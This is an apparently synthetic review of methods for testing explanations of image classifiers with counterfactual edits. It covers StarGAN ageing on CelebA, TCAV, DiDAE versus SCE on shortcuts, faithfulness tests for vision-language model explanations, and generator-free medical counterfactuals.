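A ResNet-50 was trained on celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset to decide whether a person is young. StarGAN, a generator that edits a portrait to match a list of attributes, then gave grey hair to people the network had classified as young. This changed the answer to "old" with a probability of 0.318 overall, 0.580 for men and 0.181 for women. Adding glasses almost never changed the answer (0.002).

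The glasses result is also a rough control, since it shows that passing a portrait through StarGAN alone rarely makes the network classify it as "old". It doesn't rule out a problem specific to the grey-haired portraits. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that these look worse than the others, probably because the dataset has few grey-haired people, and that this may contribute to the result. Comparing them with brown-haired portraits of equally poor quality would show how much the image quality contributes.

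Grad-CAM maps of two of the portraits highlighted a man's chin and the area around a woman's eyes. Yet changing only the man's hair to grey was enough for the network to classify him as old. The two results are compatible, because Grad-CAM marks what supports "young" in the original portrait, and the man's chin may well do so. Grey hair is evidence for "old" that the original portrait does not contain, so no map of that portrait could highlight it.

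The comparison with TCAV used a second network, which judged attractiveness. For women, TCAV gave arched eyebrows a score of 0.995, the highest of any concept, but adding them changed the answer from "unattractive" to "attractive" with a probability of only 0.034. Removing a big nose did so with a probability of 0.574. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that TCAV picks up other features that tend to accompany arched eyebrows. A simpler explanation is also possible, because a TCAV score is the share of pictures in which moving towards the concept raises the output by any amount. A concept can therefore score nearly 1 even if its effect is always too small to change the answer.

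### Is the flip real?

Editing an image can change a classifier's prediction without changing the feature the edit was meant to change. Adversarial examples do this by adding noise that people can't see. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Weighted Segmentation and Auto-Adaptive Region Selection* (2025) treats such attacks as closely related to counterfactual explanations. Both involve finding a small change to the image that leads to a different prediction.

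*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) detects adversarial flips with a second network, trained separately to imitate the first. A flip counts as genuine only if both networks switch to the new class. The idea is that noise tuned to the exact parameters of one network will usually fail on another.

Their own method, DiDAE, represents an image as a list of numbers computed by a large pretrained network. A dictionary contains directions in the space of these numbers, each ideally corresponding to one concept, such as hair colour. DiDAE edits an image by moving its representation along one direction to the highest or lowest value found in real images, and a generator turns the result into a picture. This is fast because it needs no separate search for each picture. The table compares DiDAE with SCE, an earlier method that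 Bender also worked on. Each network in the comparison had learned from images in which a shortcut predicted the label at least 98% of the time.

| Task (shortcut) | Flips confirmed by both networks: DiDAE / SCE | Pictures per second: DiDAE / SCE | Gain after retraining: DiDAE / SCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 82% / 92% | 47.8 / 0.02 | 77 / 91 |
| Blond hair (sex) | 59% / 97% | 14.3 / 0.02 | 36 / 23 |
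| Tumour in tissue (hospital) | 58% / 43% | 0.35 / 0.02 | 35 / 22 |

SCE does better in the second column on two of the three tasks, but Bender and colleagues warn that the check misses adversarial patterns that fool every network trained on the same data. In their random sample of portraits, SCE often changed the answer by painting masks and textures over the face. The check could also wrongly count an edit as adversarial if it reveals an odd shortcut that the first network relies on but its imitator never learned.

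They therefore trust the last column most. They retrain the network on edited pictures that changed only the shortcut, labelled with their original class, and measure how much of the gap to perfect accuracy disappears. The network would learn nothing about hair from a meaningless pattern. Accuracy on real images is good evidence that the edits are useful, but it depends on both the edits and the judge who sorts them. The SCE figures for hair and tumours also come from a single run each.

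Bender and colleagues use a stricter check when searching a large dictionary for shortcuts. The edited picture must change the real network's answer, and its recomputed position must confirm that it moved in the intended direction. In one experiment, they planted water jets as a shortcut for fireboats. Moving along the water-jet direction was predicted to flip 444 answers, and 92 of these flips met both conditions. For a direction labelled "hertfordshire", which would have ranked second without the check, 4 of 309 predicted flips did.

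But neither check tests whether anything else changed. In another experiment, the method found that a network used railway tracks to recognise freight cars, a shortcut nobody had reported before. The edits often rebuilt the whole scene and left a track with no car. Such a picture shows that the network can classify an image as "freight car" from the track alone, but not that adding rails to a picture of a passenger car would change the classification.

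Changing only one feature can also conflict with crossing the decision boundary directly. Bender and colleagues require, among other conditions, that a faithful counterfactual change the image in the direction that points straight across the boundary. If a network gives hair and sex equal weight, that direction changes both equally, and an edit to the hair alone lies at 45 degrees to it. After such an edit, the person's sex still supports the old answer, so the answer has a roughly even chance of flipping. An edit that fails to flip the answer may therefore still have changed a feature the network uses.

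### Explanations in words

The same test works for explanations in words. A vision-language model answers questions about a picture in text, and will usually give a reason when asked. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) checks the reason by editing the picture to change something the reason mentions. A language model extracts a visual feature from the reason and writes an editing instruction, such as turning a yellow traffic light green. An image generator makes the edit, and the vision-language model answers the same question again. The explanation passes only if a language model judges that the new answer fits the change and that the new reason acknowledges it.

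On 120 picture-question pairs, the average score ranged from 0.44 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with three other models in between. A score of 1 would mean that every explanation passed. When another language model chose the features and judged the results, Gemini's score fell to 0.56, a drop as large as its lead over the second-best model. Changing the image generator made much less difference.

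Factors other than faithfulness also affect these scores. If the generator fails to make the edit, the answer and the reason will both stay the same, and even a faithful explanation will fail the test. A model can also pass the second half of the test by describing the new picture accurately, whether or not the feature influenced its answer. The instructions given to the language model don't always isolate a feature either. They call for changing only one element, but one of their examples turns a male firefighter into a woman and replaces the fire hose with a cello. If the answer changed, it would be unclear which edit caused the change.

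### One black box explaining another

Most of these tests rely on a generator whose workings are unknown. If a generated tumour changes a scan's diagnosis, the change may come from the tumour, from something else the generator altered, or from a texture it adds to every image. Kelly and colleagues (2026) raise this objection for medical images. The problem is more serious when the generator and the classifier are trained on the same data, because both can learn the same shortcut. If every tumour scan in the training data has grey corners, the generator may add grey corners along with the tumour.

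Their alternative needs no generator. It starts from a scan that the classifier considers healthy:

1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier considers diseased.
2. Look up the ReX explanation of that scan, the small set of pixels that was enough for the diagnosis, and list the pixel values it contains.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy scan, at the centre of the other scan's explanation or wherever a doctor chooses.
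4. Move every pixel in the rectangle a little towards the nearest value on the list and run the classifier.
5. Continue with larger steps, then with larger rectangles, until the diagnosis changes or the scan has changed too much.
6. Smooth the outline of the edited area.

The method was tested on 560 brain MRI images and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had called healthy or benign, whether correctly or not. With complete explanations, which are both sufficient and necessary, it changed the diagnosis for 85% of the brain images within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and for 67% of the skin images within 0.48. LPIPS uses a neural network to approximate how different two pictures look to people.

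Two generative methods also changed most diagnoses, but their images were much further from the originals. For one of them, the pixel-by-pixel distance between every brain image it produced and the original was greater than the distance between 99% of pairs of images in the dataset. That method had also learned to turn very different scans into nearly the same image, so its output is useless for explaining any one scan. But at larger distances, the generative methods succeeded more often on skin images than Kelly and colleagues' method.

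The new method removes the generator's bias, but its edits are less closely tied to the classifier's reasons than the paper claims. ReX finds a set of pixels in particular places that is enough for a diagnosis. The new method keeps only a sorted list of their values and discards their arrangement. In effect, it gives a rectangle the brightness of a tumour without its shape. Nobody has shown that these values matter more than others, because the experiments include no control that uses values from a random part of a diseased scan. The edge of the rectangle could also affect the classifier, as the outline of the mask did in the picture of the spider's web.

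### Realistic or close

Kelly and colleagues argue that an audit doesn't need realistic pictures, because an auditor should know if a small, medically meaningless change switches the classifier's answer from "healthy" to "diseased". Bender and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and do not score how close an edited image is to the original, because an edit that spreads many tiny changes over a picture would score well but the user would learn nothing from it.

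For example, suppose a network adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01, and the total has to rise by 1 to change the answer. Raising every pixel by 0.01 is enough, and the distance (the square root of the sum of squared changes) is 1. Raising only 100 pixels also works, but each must rise by 1, and the distance is 10. A person could see and describe the second edit, even though it is farther from the original. Kelly and colleagues avoid the extreme case, where every pixel changes, by confining their edits to a rectangle.

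Keeping the edited image close to the original is better for finding out how easily the classifier's answer changes, while making it realistic is better for predicting mistakes on future photographs. To test an explanation that names a feature, the edit must above all change only that feature. The image also has to be realistic enough that a control edit of the same kind doesn't change the answer. More realism than that adds little and may require the generator to change more of the image.

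### When the surroundings depend on the object

Changing some features alone produces an impossible scene. If we remove the bridge under a car, the car hangs in mid-air. If we remove a bird from a lake but leave its reflection, the picture still contains evidence of the bird. The definition by Goyal and colleagues assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay the same, and they note that this fails when concepts exclude each other. A network will still classify the image of the floating car. Its output shows how it responds to that image, but may reveal little about how it handles real photographs.

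Bjøru and colleagues deal with this by adding a causal model of the concepts, which specifies how changing one affects the others. In their model, age influences grey hair and glasses, so making a person older sometimes adds one or both. The generator produces a portrait for each combination.

In one example, StarGAN edited a photo of a young woman to make her look older. The network still classified her as young when the edit added no grey hair or glasses, but classified her as old when it added either or both. If the concepts are treated as independent, the probability that ageing changes the classification is therefore 0. With the causal model, it is 0.121, the probability that she would have grey hair or glasses if she were old.

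That figure depends on both the network's behavior and an assumption about the world. In the causal model, a woman like her has only about a 7% chance of going grey, because few women in CelebA have grey hair. If the model assumed 50%, the result would be at least 0.5 for the same network. The model's other assumptions also need justification. The researchers used a language model to help decide which concepts cause which, and they treated age and sex as independent even though the two are correlated in the data. When several causal models fit the data, Bjøru and colleagues report a range of results. The range for this woman is narrow, from 0.121 to 0.138, but they warn that in rare cases two models that both fit the data can give opposite explanations.

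They prefer the total effect, which includes everything that follows from a change, because the direct effect depends on which concepts are on the list. For example, ageing someone changes their hair, skin and glasses. If age is the only concept on the list, the whole effect is direct, but if the list also includes every visible sign of age, then age has no direct effect.

The total effect can be misleading for finding shortcuts, though. A causal model of Waterbirds could reasonably include an effect of a bird's species on where it lives. Changing a landbird into a waterbird would then usually add a lake, and the lake's effect on the network would count as part of the bird's effect. A network that relied only on the water would seem to recognise birds. Detecting this shortcut requires changing only the lake and keeping the bird, even if that combination would be rare in nature.
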